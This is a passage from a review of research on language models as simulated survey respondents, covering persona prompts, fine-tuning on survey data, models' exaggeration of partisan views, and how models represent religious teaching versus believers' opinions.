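Suppose a model's stated percentages for four options are 30, 40, 20 and 10, but its probabilities for the answer letters are 90, 8, 1 and 1 percent. With a weight of w = 0.2 on the letter probabilities, the mixture is about 42, 34, 16 and 8 percent. The first option now ranks highest, as it does in the letter probabilities, and the rest still resemble the stated percentages.

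Across six models and three collections of survey questions, the mixture's top answer matched the model's own choice 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for the stated percentages. But the mixture was less accurate, with an average total variation distance from the survey of 0.338, compared with 0.288.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the percentages are for. Liu and colleagues chose to weight a point of consistency the same as a point of accuracy. A company that runs simulated respondents may well want a figure that reflects how those respondents will answer. The mixture also removes an oddity in the country rankings, where Mongolia drops from second to tenth for OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. But the mixture is worse for someone who wants to know what a group thinks, because it moves a fairly good estimate towards the model's own habits.

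### What a persona prompt adds

A persona prompt is useful for learning about a group only if the answers depend on the group in the right way. One test is to remove the persona and see whether the answers get worse.

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two small models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, using 31 World Values Survey questions and the records of 2,596 Americans. The models answered each question as a particular respondent, described by up to eight traits such as age, education, religion and occupation, and also under the same instructions without the description. Random guessing would match a person's real answer 27.3 percent of the time.

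| | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Results hardly changed on most questions, but got much better or much worse on a few. The biggest shifts tended to occur in the smallest subgroups, where estimates are also the noisiest.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, ran a more severe test on Mistral-7B, a small base model, using 169 groups defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt and measured how far the model's predicted answers moved towards the new group's real ones. They moved by 0.004 on average, less than 2 percent of their error of about 0.37. In one example, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but the swap moved the predicted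 answer by 1.7 points. In a post-trained version of the model, the predictions moved by 3.9 percent of their error.

Robbani also looked inside the model, Mistral-7B, and found that it does have some information about these groups. It has 1,024 attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. In some of them, groups with similar opinions had similar internal representations, and the correlation between the model's arrangement of the groups and the real one was as high as 0.63. A simple statistical model that used one of these heads as input produced percentages 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey than Mistral-7B's own answers.

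Most of the improvement had little to do with hidden knowledge of groups. For groups defined by age and party, the model's own answers had an average error of 0.300, and the best reading of its internals reduced this to 0.211. Averaging the real answers of all the other groups to the same question gave 0.133. The readings were better at predicting how Americans in general answer a question, and almost useless for telling which groups agree with it more than others. As in da Silva and colleagues' tests, predictions that ignored who was answering were more accurate than the model's predictions for specific groups.

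Larger models can also fail to adapt their answers to the person they are simulating. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 answer 16 World Values Survey questions on gender, politics and religion as 100 real people from around the world. The models picked the person's exact answer only slightly more often than chance. One man with a middle level of education, born in the 1970s, agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. The model answering as him strongly disagreed, giving the reason that he valued education equally for both.

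Yu and colleagues tried to make these views less fixed by having the model write several claims that people with each trait might make, then answer with those claims in its context. The answers became more varied but not reliably more accurate. On half of the questions, all the claims supported the same side, whatever trait was in the prompt.

### Why the studies disagree

In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, however, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) found that personas consistently brought the combined answers of simulated people closer to the real response distribution. They tested six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on four surveys from the United States and Germany, and described each simulated person by five attributes. From each survey they picked the ten questions on which people disagreed most and the ten on which they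 disagreed least, and personas worked best on the most divisive ones.

Much of the conflict comes from what each study scores. Taday Morocho and colleagues and Yu and colleagues checked whether a model gave the same answer as a particular person. Fröhling and colleagues added up all the answers and compared the totals. These tests can favour opposite models. Suppose 60 percent of a group favours a policy. A model that always answers "favour" matches 60 percent of individuals, although it makes the group look unanimous. A model that answers "favour" 60 percent of the time at random has the group exactly right, but it matches only

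0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent

of individuals. Unless the model has information that separates the people in favour from the people against, a test of individual answers rewards flattening.

In practice, too, a model can rank very differently at predicting individuals and at reproducing the spread of answers. In Huang and colleagues' ranking of 20 models, Claude Opus 4.6 came third at predicting individuals and ninth at reproducing the spread, while Centaur-70B came eighteenth at predicting individuals and second at reproducing the spread.

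Some of the benefit of personas in Fröhling and colleagues' study probably comes from varying the prompt at all. For the comparison without personas, they gave the model an identical prompt once for every person in the survey. A model that gets the same prompt thousands of times will often return much the same answer, which is bound to score badly on a divisive question. One of their persona methods chose the same five attributes for every question, whether or not they were relevant, and still did better than using no persona.

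The best personas used the attributes most closely linked to the question in the survey data, which could include a person's other opinions. Taday Morocho and colleagues used only background traits and left out even political party. Background traits may provide little information, since they usually explain less than 10 percent of the variation in how people judge texts, according to Fröhling and colleagues' summary of work by Hu and Collier.

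In practice, finding out which attributes matter requires survey data. Fröhling and colleagues also let the language models choose the attributes from the wording of the questions. Those personas did worse, and the models often chose different attributes when asked again.

Some of the disagreement between studies remains unexplained. Earlier studies of people labelling texts, which Fröhling and colleagues cite, found that models with personas did better where people agreed, not where they disagreed. Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models kept a fair amount of the real structure between groups, but Robbani's hardly responded to the group. Those two studies differ in the model, in how narrow the groups were, and in whether the model wrote a reply or chose a letter, so it is unclear which difference explains the results.

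### The case for simulated respondents, and the tests against it

Defenders of simulated respondents can point to better results. In some settings, Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 respondents came close to how subgroups of Americans really answered. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people, built a simulated version of each from the interview, and tested whether it reproduced that person's survey answers, personality traits and behaviour in experiments. Fröhling and colleagues report that the agents built from interviews predicted survey answers best, and that agents built from a person's earlier survey answers did about as well. Agents given only age, gender, race and political ideology did much worse.

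This argument is serious, because a persona made of four traits leaves out nearly everything that leads a person to an opinion, and a model can hardly be expected to supply the rest. But interview-based agents serve a different purpose from persona prompts. They use what particular people told an interviewer to predict how those people would answer other questions. Someone who wants to know what Catholics think would still have to find and interview a representative sample of Catholics, which is the expensive part of a survey.

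Bisbee and colleagues, in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), object that even a good overall match can mislead. As Taday Morocho and colleagues summarize the paper, synthetic answers varied too little, changed with prompt wording and model updates, and altered the links between variables. For example, a political scientist may want to know whether going to church predicts a person's view of the death penalty once party is taken into account. A simulated sample could have the right share of supporters overall and still give the wrong answer, because the model has tied the opinion too closely to party. Bisbee and colleagues could not recover relationships already known from the real survey.

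The polling firm Verasight has tested whether simulated respondents could replace a poll. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the answer, but it published its prompts and question wording, and its results fit fairly well with the academic work. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four experiments.

The earliest experiment gave GPT-4o-mini the demographic traits and party of 1,500 real respondents. Its estimate of Donald Trump's approval was only about four points off, but some subgroup estimates were off by up to 30 points, and the model gave approving answers for about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump. In the next experiment, the firm added voting records, an opinion on tariffs and a newer model, GPT-5. These changes made the answers to some questions more accurate and others less accurate.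 A third experiment used GPT-5.2 on 52 questions about politics and other subjects such as health care, education and technology, and its estimates were off by 14.5 points on average.

In their last experiment, Morris and colleagues tried to make the method work as well as possible. They drew 1,000 people from census records and used about 15,000 real survey interviews to assign each a likely party, ideology, past vote, view of their own finances and source of news. GPT-5.4 then reasoned through each profile and gave a probability for every answer instead of a single reply. In one version, they averaged the combined result with the model's direct estimate for the whole country. This mixes emulation with estimation, and it helped most on difficult questions.

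| Question | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Which party to vote for in Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 |
| Tariffs | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |

On the two best questions, the simulation was about as good as another poll of 1,000 people. Pollsters have already published thousands of results on those questions, so a simulated poll adds the least there. The strike in Venezuela happened after the model's training ended. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error by only a tenth of a point, because the errors came from the method, not from chance.

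The average error was larger by party than nationally, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The model's estimates for both parties were too close to an even split, the opposite of what Grief-Albert and colleagues saw in post-trained models. The design may be partly responsible. Verasight predicted each simulated person's party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, which could easily produce more Democrats with conservative views, or Republicans with liberal ones, than exist. Asking for probabilities instead of one reply also counteracts exaggeration. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the simulation's design as well as the language model.

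Adding current news to the prompt didn't help Verasight's simulations. The simulated people moved towards the national average and became much less varied. Step-by-step reasoning helped the most, reducing the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Yu and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from reasoning, but they gave their models far less information to reason about.

### Training models on survey answers

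If a model has information about groups but doesn't use it when it answers, developers can try to train it to do so by fine-tuning it on survey results. The aim is to move the probability it gives each answer letter towards the share of the group that chose that answer. This targets the overconfidence directly, because the model learns from the whole distribution of responses rather than from one correct answer.

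Cao and colleagues (2025) trained models on country-level results from global surveys. According to Taday Morocho and colleagues, this brought the models' answers closer to the real ones, even for questions and countries not included in training. Suh and colleagues (2025) used similar training for American groups, with a dataset called SubPOP. Robbani describes their results as strong on surveys like those in the training data and weaker on unseen ones. The two findings are compatible, because a model can do worse on a new survey than on a familiar one and still do better than it did before training.

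Huang and colleagues measured how much such training helps, though on economic games and personality questionnaires, not the opinions of named groups. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, and a large one, Llama-3.3-70B, on about 650,000 examples. The match with the overall distribution of human behaviour improved by 46 to 63 percent, but predictions for individuals improved by only 4 to 12 percent. The models had mostly learned how people behave in general, and much less about how individuals differ.

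That is a weakness if the purpose is to describe groups, and it agrees with da Silva and colleagues' result for Mexico, where training on the country's survey answers corrected the national average but not the differences between groups. Robbani suspects that fine-tuning teaches a model new ways of answering a particular survey instead of connecting its answers to what it already represents about groups, but nobody has tested this yet. Morris and colleagues point out that simulated respondents fail worst on opinions about new events, and that someone would have to run the survey before a model could be fine-tuned on those opinions.

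## Do models exaggerate the views of parties and ideological groups?

Language models often describe Republicans as more conservative than they are and Democrats as more liberal, which exaggerates the difference between the two groups. People do this too, and a theory of why they do it provides a way to measure it in models.

### How a real difference becomes a stereotype

Red hair is part of the stereotype of the Irish, though only about 10 percent of people of Irish descent have it. It comes to mind because it is even rarer elsewhere, at less than 2 percent of the world's population. In *Stereotypes* (2016), Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues call such a trait representative of the group, and measure how representative it is with a likelihood ratio:

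R = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

For red hair, R is above 5. According to the theory, people judging a group give too much weight to traits with a high R, even if few members have them. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applied this theory to language models. One of its examples is the stereotype that Republicans are wealthy. More than half of the richest 1 percent of Americans are Republicans, but they can't be more than a few percent of all Republicans.

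The most representative answer to a survey question can also differ from the most common one. On a seven-point scale about defence spending, the most common answer among Republicans was 4, the midpoint. The most representative answer was 6, which Republicans chose 2.36 times as often as Democrats did. Someone who thinks the typical Republican would answer 6 is wrong, although the belief reflects a real difference between the parties.

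For averages, the theory leads to a simple equation:

predicted mean = (1 + γ) × own group's mean − γ × other group's mean

This is called the "kernel of truth" equation because the error is based on a real difference between the groups. The predicted mean for a group is its true mean plus γ times the gap between the groups. If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. A positive γ moves the prediction away from the other group, and a negative γ moves it closer.

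Suppose Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3. Jeoung and colleagues found a γ of 0.44 for human survey respondents, which predicts that people will place Republicans at 1.44 × 5 − 0.44 × 3 = 5.88. For GPT-4, γ was 0.89, which gives 6.78. If the same γ applies to Democrats, GPT-4 places them at 1.22. The predicted gap between the parties is then 5.56 points instead of the actual 2, almost the full width of the scale.

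### Where models place the parties

Jeoung and colleagues took ten questions on subjects such as abortion, defence spending and health insurance from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Respondents place themselves on a scale and say where they think each party stands. The researchers had six models place the parties on the same scales, 20 times per question. They also used answers from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats to a moral foundations questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

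| | γ, political questions | γ, moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | no data |

On the political questions, every model exaggerated more than the human respondents did on average. But the results varied widely around the averages, with standard deviations of 0.71 to 2.19 for the models and 1.16 for the respondents. When the parties barely differ on a question, a small error produces a very large γ. In the example above, a γ of 1.66 would put Republicans at 8.3 on a seven-point scale, so values that high can only come from questions with smaller gaps between the parties.

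A more basic problem with the comparison is that voters placed themselves, while the models placed "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party". A model could reasonably take the party's name to mean its platform or leadership. If a party's politicians are further from the centre than its voters, a correct answer about the party counts as exaggeration. This ambiguity can't explain why the models' γ is higher than the human γ, since the respondents who placed the parties were given the same wording.

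The age of the survey data might explain the apparent exaggeration, though. As many as 17,096 Republicans answered one of the questions, which suggests that the researchers pooled several decades of surveys. *Visualizing "We the People"* (2026) points out that the parties used to overlap much more than they do now, so a model that described today's parties correctly would look extreme next to an average that includes the 1980s. For five of the six models, γ is lower on the moral questionnaire, which comes from a dataset published in 2019, but the change of subject could also be the reason.

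A study of political conversations with chatbots, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), happens to avoid both problems. The researchers asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans how much they agreed with six statements about buying environmentally friendly products. GPT-4o then rated the same statements, answering as a typical member of each party.

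| Mean rating, from 1 to 5 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real partisans | 4.15 | 3.73 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 4.58 | 3.08 | 1.49 |

The model made the gap about three and a half times its actual size. In the equation, γ is about 1.0 for Democrats and 1.5 for Republicans, within the range of Jeoung and colleagues' political results. The six statements all concern one subject, but here neither the wording nor old data can explain the exaggeration.

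It is less clear that representativeness causes the exaggeration. Jeoung and colleagues compared the question on defence spending with one on which the most common Republican answer was also the most representative. GPT-4 placed Republicans 1.36 points too high on defence spending and 0.89 points too high on the other question, and three other models showed the same pattern. The theory predicts this difference, but two questions are very little evidence.

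### Warning the model about stereotypes

People can often correct themselves when they realise they are relying on a stereotype, so Jeoung and colleagues tried prompts that might have the same effect on models. In an "awareness" prompt, they explained the bias before asking the question. In a "reasoning" prompt, they asked the model to justify its answer. In a "feedback" prompt, they showed the model its first answer, explained the bias and asked for a revision.

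One measure of exaggeration, κ, is the likelihood ratio for the answer that most distinguishes a party in the model's replies, divided by the share of real party members who chose that answer. A high κ means that the model treats an answer that is uncommon among the party's real members as characteristic of the party.

| κ, political questions | No warning | Awareness | Reasoning | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
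| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

The same calculation on real survey answers gives 17.8. All three prompts greatly lowered the four highest scores but had little effect on the two models that were already below the human figure.

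These improvements are probably smaller than they look, because κ also rises when a model repeats the same answer. In 13 of 20 cases, GPT-4 placed a party at the same point all 20 times. If a model always answers 5 for Republicans and 3 for Democrats, the likelihood ratio reaches its maximum, even if 5 and 3 are the correct averages. A prompt that only makes the replies more varied will therefore lower κ. The prompts take almost no effort to use, but a lower κ doesn't show that the model describes the average Republican more accurately.

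### Newer models and the party label

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), an unfinished draft, covers a much wider range of models, including GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash. The abstract gives the number as 18, but the results list about 30. The models answered 30 policy questions as stand-ins for participants in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an American survey with more than 17,000 respondents. The table shows how far simulated support for a policy was from actual support on the median question.

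| Median error, in percentage points | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 19.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 |

The national figures look reasonably accurate because the errors for the two parties partly cancel out. Every model was less accurate about Republicans than about Democrats, and the newer models were not consistently better than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

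Shor and colleagues also combined each respondent's 30 answers into a single position from left to right. On their measure of polarisation, 26 of 27 models set the parties further apart than the survey did. Their draft doesn't define the measure, but it seems to be the percentage by which a model widened the gap between the parties. GPT-5 mini scored 94 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 271. The medians were 120 and 160 for the two smallest classes of model and about 260 for the largest and the cloud-based ones, so the problem doesn't seem to go away as models become more capable.

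The models probably exaggerate because they rely too heavily on the party label. The researchers estimated how strongly each of a respondent's traits predicts their real answers and their simulated ones. Party was a much stronger predictor of the simulated answers on every issue. This fits Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that post-trained models roughly doubled the real distances between groups when answering as their members.

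A model that relies on party should do worst with people whose other traits suggest different views. Shor and colleagues report that accuracy drops sharply for rarer groups such as Black Republicans, but their results only partly support this, and they tested it only with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model correctly identified which side the majority took on 83 percent of issues for White Republicans and 50 percent for Black Republicans, but its mean error was similar for the two groups, at 29 and 27 points. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, for a margin of error of about nine points, so it may have the majority wrong on closely divided issues.

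The order of the facts in the prompt also mattered. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same information about the same 200 people in 100 different orders. On 13 of the 30 issues, the highest and lowest estimates of support were at least 10 points apart. Support for one abortion policy ranged from 21 to 41 percent. These are the extremes of 100 runs, and the standard deviation was never more than 4 points. Some of the variation may also be chance. Still, a single run could produce one of the extreme results.

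Different companies' models may also have different stereotypes. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave simulated partisans briefing material and tested how it changed their agreement with statements about each party, such as that its members "just don't know enough". GPT-5.1's answers moved in the wrong direction on statements about the opposing party and too far on statements about the partisans' own party. Gemini's answers moved about as much as real people's on the opposing party, but in the wrong direction on the partisans' own. The study concludes that GPT-5.1 stereotypes partisans as hostile to their opponents, while Gemini stereotypes them as loyal to their own side.

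### Partisans misjudge each other too

Models learn about parties from people, who often misjudge them. Ahler and Sood (2018) found that most Americans greatly overestimate how many members of each party belong to the groups stereotypically associated with it. According to the summary in *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), people who said they followed politics closely were the furthest off. A report by the organisation More in Common, cited in *Visualizing "We the People"*, found that partisans think 55 percent of their opponents hold extreme views, when the real figure is about 30 percent. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), participants overestimated the other party's support for political violence and undemocratic practices on every question.

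So it matters whether a model is further from the truth than the person who consults it. In Jeoung and colleagues' data, the models were worse than people. Lira Luttges and colleagues got a mixed result, because they asked each party's members to estimate the other side's ratings of the six environmental statements. They give the errors in standard deviations:

| Error about | Opposing partisans | GPT-4o |
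|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 1.49 | 0.61 |
| Democrats | 0.24 | 0.56 |

The average Republican moderately supported green products, but Democrats thought the average Republican opposed them. GPT-4o also underestimated Republicans' support, but by less than half as much. Republicans estimated Democrats' views fairly accurately, and better than GPT-4o did.

Democrats and Republicans both estimated the other party's views more accurately after talking for ten minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that spoke as a typical member of that party. Democrats improved about three times as much as Republicans. An exaggerated portrayal can evidently still correct a less accurate belief. The Republicans' improvement is odd, though, because the model's ratings were further from the truth than their own guesses. Perhaps what the chatbot said in conversation was more accurate than its ratings.

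A different standard applies when a model plays a partisan. Real Democrats have mistaken ideas about Republicans, so a faithful simulation of a Democrat has to make the same mistakes. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this. The researchers replaced the usual short persona prompt with a long life story, and generated about 40,000 of them. For each story, a base model answered a series of open-ended interview questions with its earlier answers in view, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted the story or made no sense. The researchers then gave each imaginary person a demographic questionnaire and matched the results to the participants in real studies.

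In one of these studies, a 2022 Pew survey, partisans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The hostility gap is the difference between how members of the two parties rate the same party. The effect size is that gap divided by the spread of the answers, so it increases when respondents' answers are too similar.

| Ratings of Democrats | Hostility gap | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
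| Real partisans | 1.63 | 2.21 |
| Base models, short demographic prompts | 0.05 to 0.69 | 0.05 to 0.80 |
| Base models, long backstories | 0.70 to 1.26 | 0.82 to 1.36 |
| GPT-4o agents | 1.26 | 3.63 |

With short prompts, the base models showed far too little hostility between the parties. The backstories brought them closer to real partisans, but they still showed too little hostility. The GPT-4o agents, which reasoned from expert-style summaries of the backstories, had a realistic average gap but far too little variation around it. The results were similar for a survey on whether each party would undermine democracy to stay in power.

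GPT-4o was worse at simulating what partisans think the other side thinks of them. Real partisans overestimate how extreme the other party's ratings are. The simulated Democrats underestimated it, and the simulated Republicans exaggerated it only about a third as much as real ones. Models can therefore overstate the distance between the parties when describing them, yet fail to reproduce the mistakes that partisans make about each other.

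### When more detail makes the portrait worse

Kang and colleagues' simulations improved as the backstories got longer. Other researchers have found that additional detail turns a partisan into a caricature.

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, simulated 1,186 real users of the social network X who had discussed the 2024 American presidential election. Six models replied to posts that these users had answered. One version of the prompt gave only a score for the user's political leaning, and the other contained the user's profile and 30 of their past posts. An automatic classifier labelled each reply as favouring Democrats, favouring Republicans or neutral.

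Given only the score, the models often wrote replies that were less partisan than the real ones. Given the past posts, DeepSeek favoured Republicans in 95 percent of its replies as Republican users, up from 45 percent, and was neutral in only 13 percent of its replies as neutral users, down from 71 percent. The models also overused partisan markers. About 4 percent of the real replies contained a hashtag and 13 percent an emoji, while over 49 percent of Mistral's replies contained them. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. The distortion was stronger for right-leaning users. When given the past posts, Google's models also wrote toxic replies more often than the real users, whose replies were toxic about 5 percent of the time.

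Nudo and colleagues collected posts about the election, so the models had only each person's political arguments to work from. The researchers acknowledge that posts on other subjects might have led to different results.

Descriptions that hardly mention politics can also lead models to exaggerate a group's views. Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, had four models answer moral foundations questions as liberals and conservatives, and compared the answers with those of 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives in an earlier study. When the prompt named only the ideology, the models were off by 0.03 to 0.29 points for liberals and 0.44 to 0.80 points for conservatives on a six-point scale. When the researchers added personas, such as a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa, the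 models overstated how much conservatives care about authority and purity by about 1.4 points each, or more than two standard deviations.

Part of this comes from the models' tendency to agree with moral statements of every kind more than people do, rather than from political stereotyping. The human data is also more than 15 years old. But the tendency to agree doesn't explain why the errors for authority and purity grew so much when the models took on a persona.

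Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) offer an explanation in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*. A survey records a position on every question, including those the respondent rarely thinks about. When the survey is turned into a persona, each answer becomes a permanent instruction. For example, a respondent who rated the National Rifle Association 5 out of 100 becomes an agent with "You hate" the NRA in its prompt for every decision it makes.

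The study simulated Twitter with up to 500 agents, using four models that included GPT-5.4 mini. It took the agents' personas from the 2020 American National Election Studies and removed political statements from them in stages, first what the agent loves and hates, then its party, then its past vote. The agents kept their ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues they considered important.

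With the full personas, the network split almost completely along party lines. Removing the partisan statements brought ties between the parties close to the levels in real Twitter networks. In one of those networks, from 2012, 33 percent of liberal users followed conservatives and 20 percent of conservatives followed liberals. Removing the statements only from the agents' public profiles had little effect, so the polarisation came mostly from the agents' own instructions rather than from how they saw each other. Adding hobbies and other non-political interests to the personas didn't reduce the polarisation.

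Leaving out partisan statements is therefore an easy but partial remedy. None of the versions matched the real networks on every measure, and Michailidis and colleagues warn that getting one outcome right doesn't show that the agents behave like people. The remedy also doesn't help someone who wants to know what Republicans think, since the prompt then has to name the party.

It is unclear why long backstories helped in one study while extra detail did harm in others. Kang and colleagues used base models for their backstories, which describe whole lives, not just political opinions. Adding hobbies did not help, which suggests that the type of model matters more than the non-political content, but none of these studies varied both.

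Models also exaggerate how much partisans associate with members of their own party. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared model-generated social networks with people's reports of how many Democrats and Republicans they know. Two Llama models and the larger of two Qwen models gave Democratic voters too many Democratic contacts and Republican voters too few Democratic contacts. Larger models did not match the reports any better.

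### Finer ideologies and other countries

Most of this research divides Americans into two camps, which leaves out distinctions that matter to the people concerned. For example, some on the left want to ban fossil fuels immediately, while others want a gradual transition to renewable energy. In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tested whether models can distinguish five positions, from "progressive left" to "conservative right". They collected about 250,000 statements by 447 American politicians and placed the politicians on this spectrum using the bills that members of Congress had co-sponsored. They then fine-tuned three small models, first towards the left or right in general and then towards one of the five positions.

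Fine-tuning made the models much better at representing the separate positions, and naming the position in the prompt added little. A user who asks a chatbot to distinguish progressives from other people on the left can only change the prompt. The researchers tested the models mostly by comparing them with politicians, so a model could pass and still be wrong about voters who use the same labels.

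Outside the United States, there is some evidence that models represent certain parties better than others, but very little on whether they exaggerate parties' views. *Polistemics* (2026), which tests models as sources of political information, found recurring differences between German parties, including in how well the models represented their positions. Models can also fail without exaggerating, by giving answers too vague to help a voter. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), for example, a GPT model replied that the German Social Democrats' position on genetically modified plants "can vary".

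*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulated Swiss members of parliament using data from 2003 to 2023 and had them rate party press releases about later bills. The study compared these ratings with ones that a model derived from the same politicians' speeches on those bills. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats, 0.54 for the Greens, and lower for the other parties. Correlation can't be used to detect exaggeration, because a model that doubled every distance between the parties would still have a correlation of 1.

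Exaggeration is also harder to define where there are many parties, because the likelihood ratio and γ both depend on the comparison group. In the United States, Republicans are the obvious comparison group for Democrats. But the German Social Democrats have the Christian Democrats to their right and Die Linke to their left. If the theory is correct, a model will place the Social Democrats too far left when it contrasts them with the Christian Democrats and too far right when it contrasts them with Die Linke. Averaging over both kinds of answer could cancel out the two errors and make the model look accurate.

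## Do models represent religions accurately, both in their teaching and in what believers think?

A model that speaks for a religion has to represent both what the religion teaches and what its members think, and it can easily report one as the other. Religions usually change their teaching much more slowly than parties change their platforms, and many members may disagree with the teaching in the meantime. A party can drop a position from its platform within four years, as the Democrats did with the death penalty.

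### Catholic teaching and Catholic opinion on contraception

The Catholic Church's position on contraception is easy to look up. The Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* calls any action meant to make procreation impossible "intrinsically evil", but lets married couples space their children by abstaining from sex on fertile days. The U.S. bishops' conference (USCCB) quotes a Vatican text that calls the teaching "definitive and irreformable". The pope reaffirmed the teaching in October 2026, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope, in audience on Vatican II, upholds Council’s teaching on contraception*.

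Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be 'More Inclusive'* (2025) reports on a survey of 1,787 American Catholics, 84 percent of whom said the Church should allow Catholics to use birth control, contrary to its current teaching. The figure was 72 percent among those who go to Mass at least weekly and 90 percent among the rest.

A chatbot could write any of these sentences about the subject:

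| Sentence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Catholic Church teaches that contraception is wrong. | True | The Catechism states it. |
| The Catholic Church forbids couples to plan when they have children. | False | The Catechism permits natural methods for "just reasons". |
| Most American Catholics think the Church should allow birth control. | True | 84 percent said so. |
| American Catholics who go to Mass every week side with the Church on birth control. | False | 72 percent of them want the Church to allow it. |
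| Catholics believe that contraception is wrong. | Misleading | It matches the teaching, but a reader could take it as a report of members' opinions. |
| Most American Catholics see nothing wrong with contraception. | Not shown | Pew asked what the Church should allow, not what is right. |

Pew's question doesn't establish the last sentence, though it may well be true. Someone might think contraception is wrong and still want the Church to leave the decision to couples. "Birth control" can also include the natural methods the Church already accepts. Pew acknowledges that it sometimes gave up theological precision for wording most people would understand.

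On some questions, the majority view depends on which Catholics one asks. Half of American Catholics want the Church to recognise the marriages of gay and lesbian couples, but 66 percent of weekly Mass-goers, about three in ten of all Catholics, say it should not. The majority view may also depend on where Catholics live. The Washington Times (2024) reports a survey in which most Catholics in the United States and six Latin American countries wanted the Church to permit birth control, but the survey did not cover Africa, Asia or Europe.

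Official positions also differ in how binding they are. The Catholic Church doesn't let most of its priests marry, but it regards celibacy as a discipline, not a doctrine, and it has some married priests. A model that writes "Catholic doctrine forbids priests to marry" misstates the doctrine, though it describes the usual practice correctly.

A model can avoid most of these mistakes by saying where a claim comes from, such as the Catechism for the teaching, or a survey, with its country and date, for what members believe. The main studies of models and religion look at either teaching or opinion, but not both on the same question, so they don't test whether models distinguish the two.

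### Religious opinion in Asia

The largest check against believers' opinions is *Mind the Gap*, which compares five models with three Pew surveys, one each from India, East Asia, and South and Southeast Asia, covering 12 countries and territories in all. As Santurkar and colleagues did for OpinionQA, it derives each model's response distribution from the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, then compares it with the weighted answers of each country's population.

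The study concludes that models represent Asian opinion well in general but consistently fail on religion. Its own breakdown by subject gives only partial support to that conclusion. These are the alignment scores for the two commercial models:

| Subject of the question | GPT-4o-Mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 0.952 | 0.946 |
| Age, education, language and similar traits | 0.888 | 0.908 |
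| Other non-religious subjects | 0.928 | 0.895 |
| Religion | 0.902 | 0.899 |

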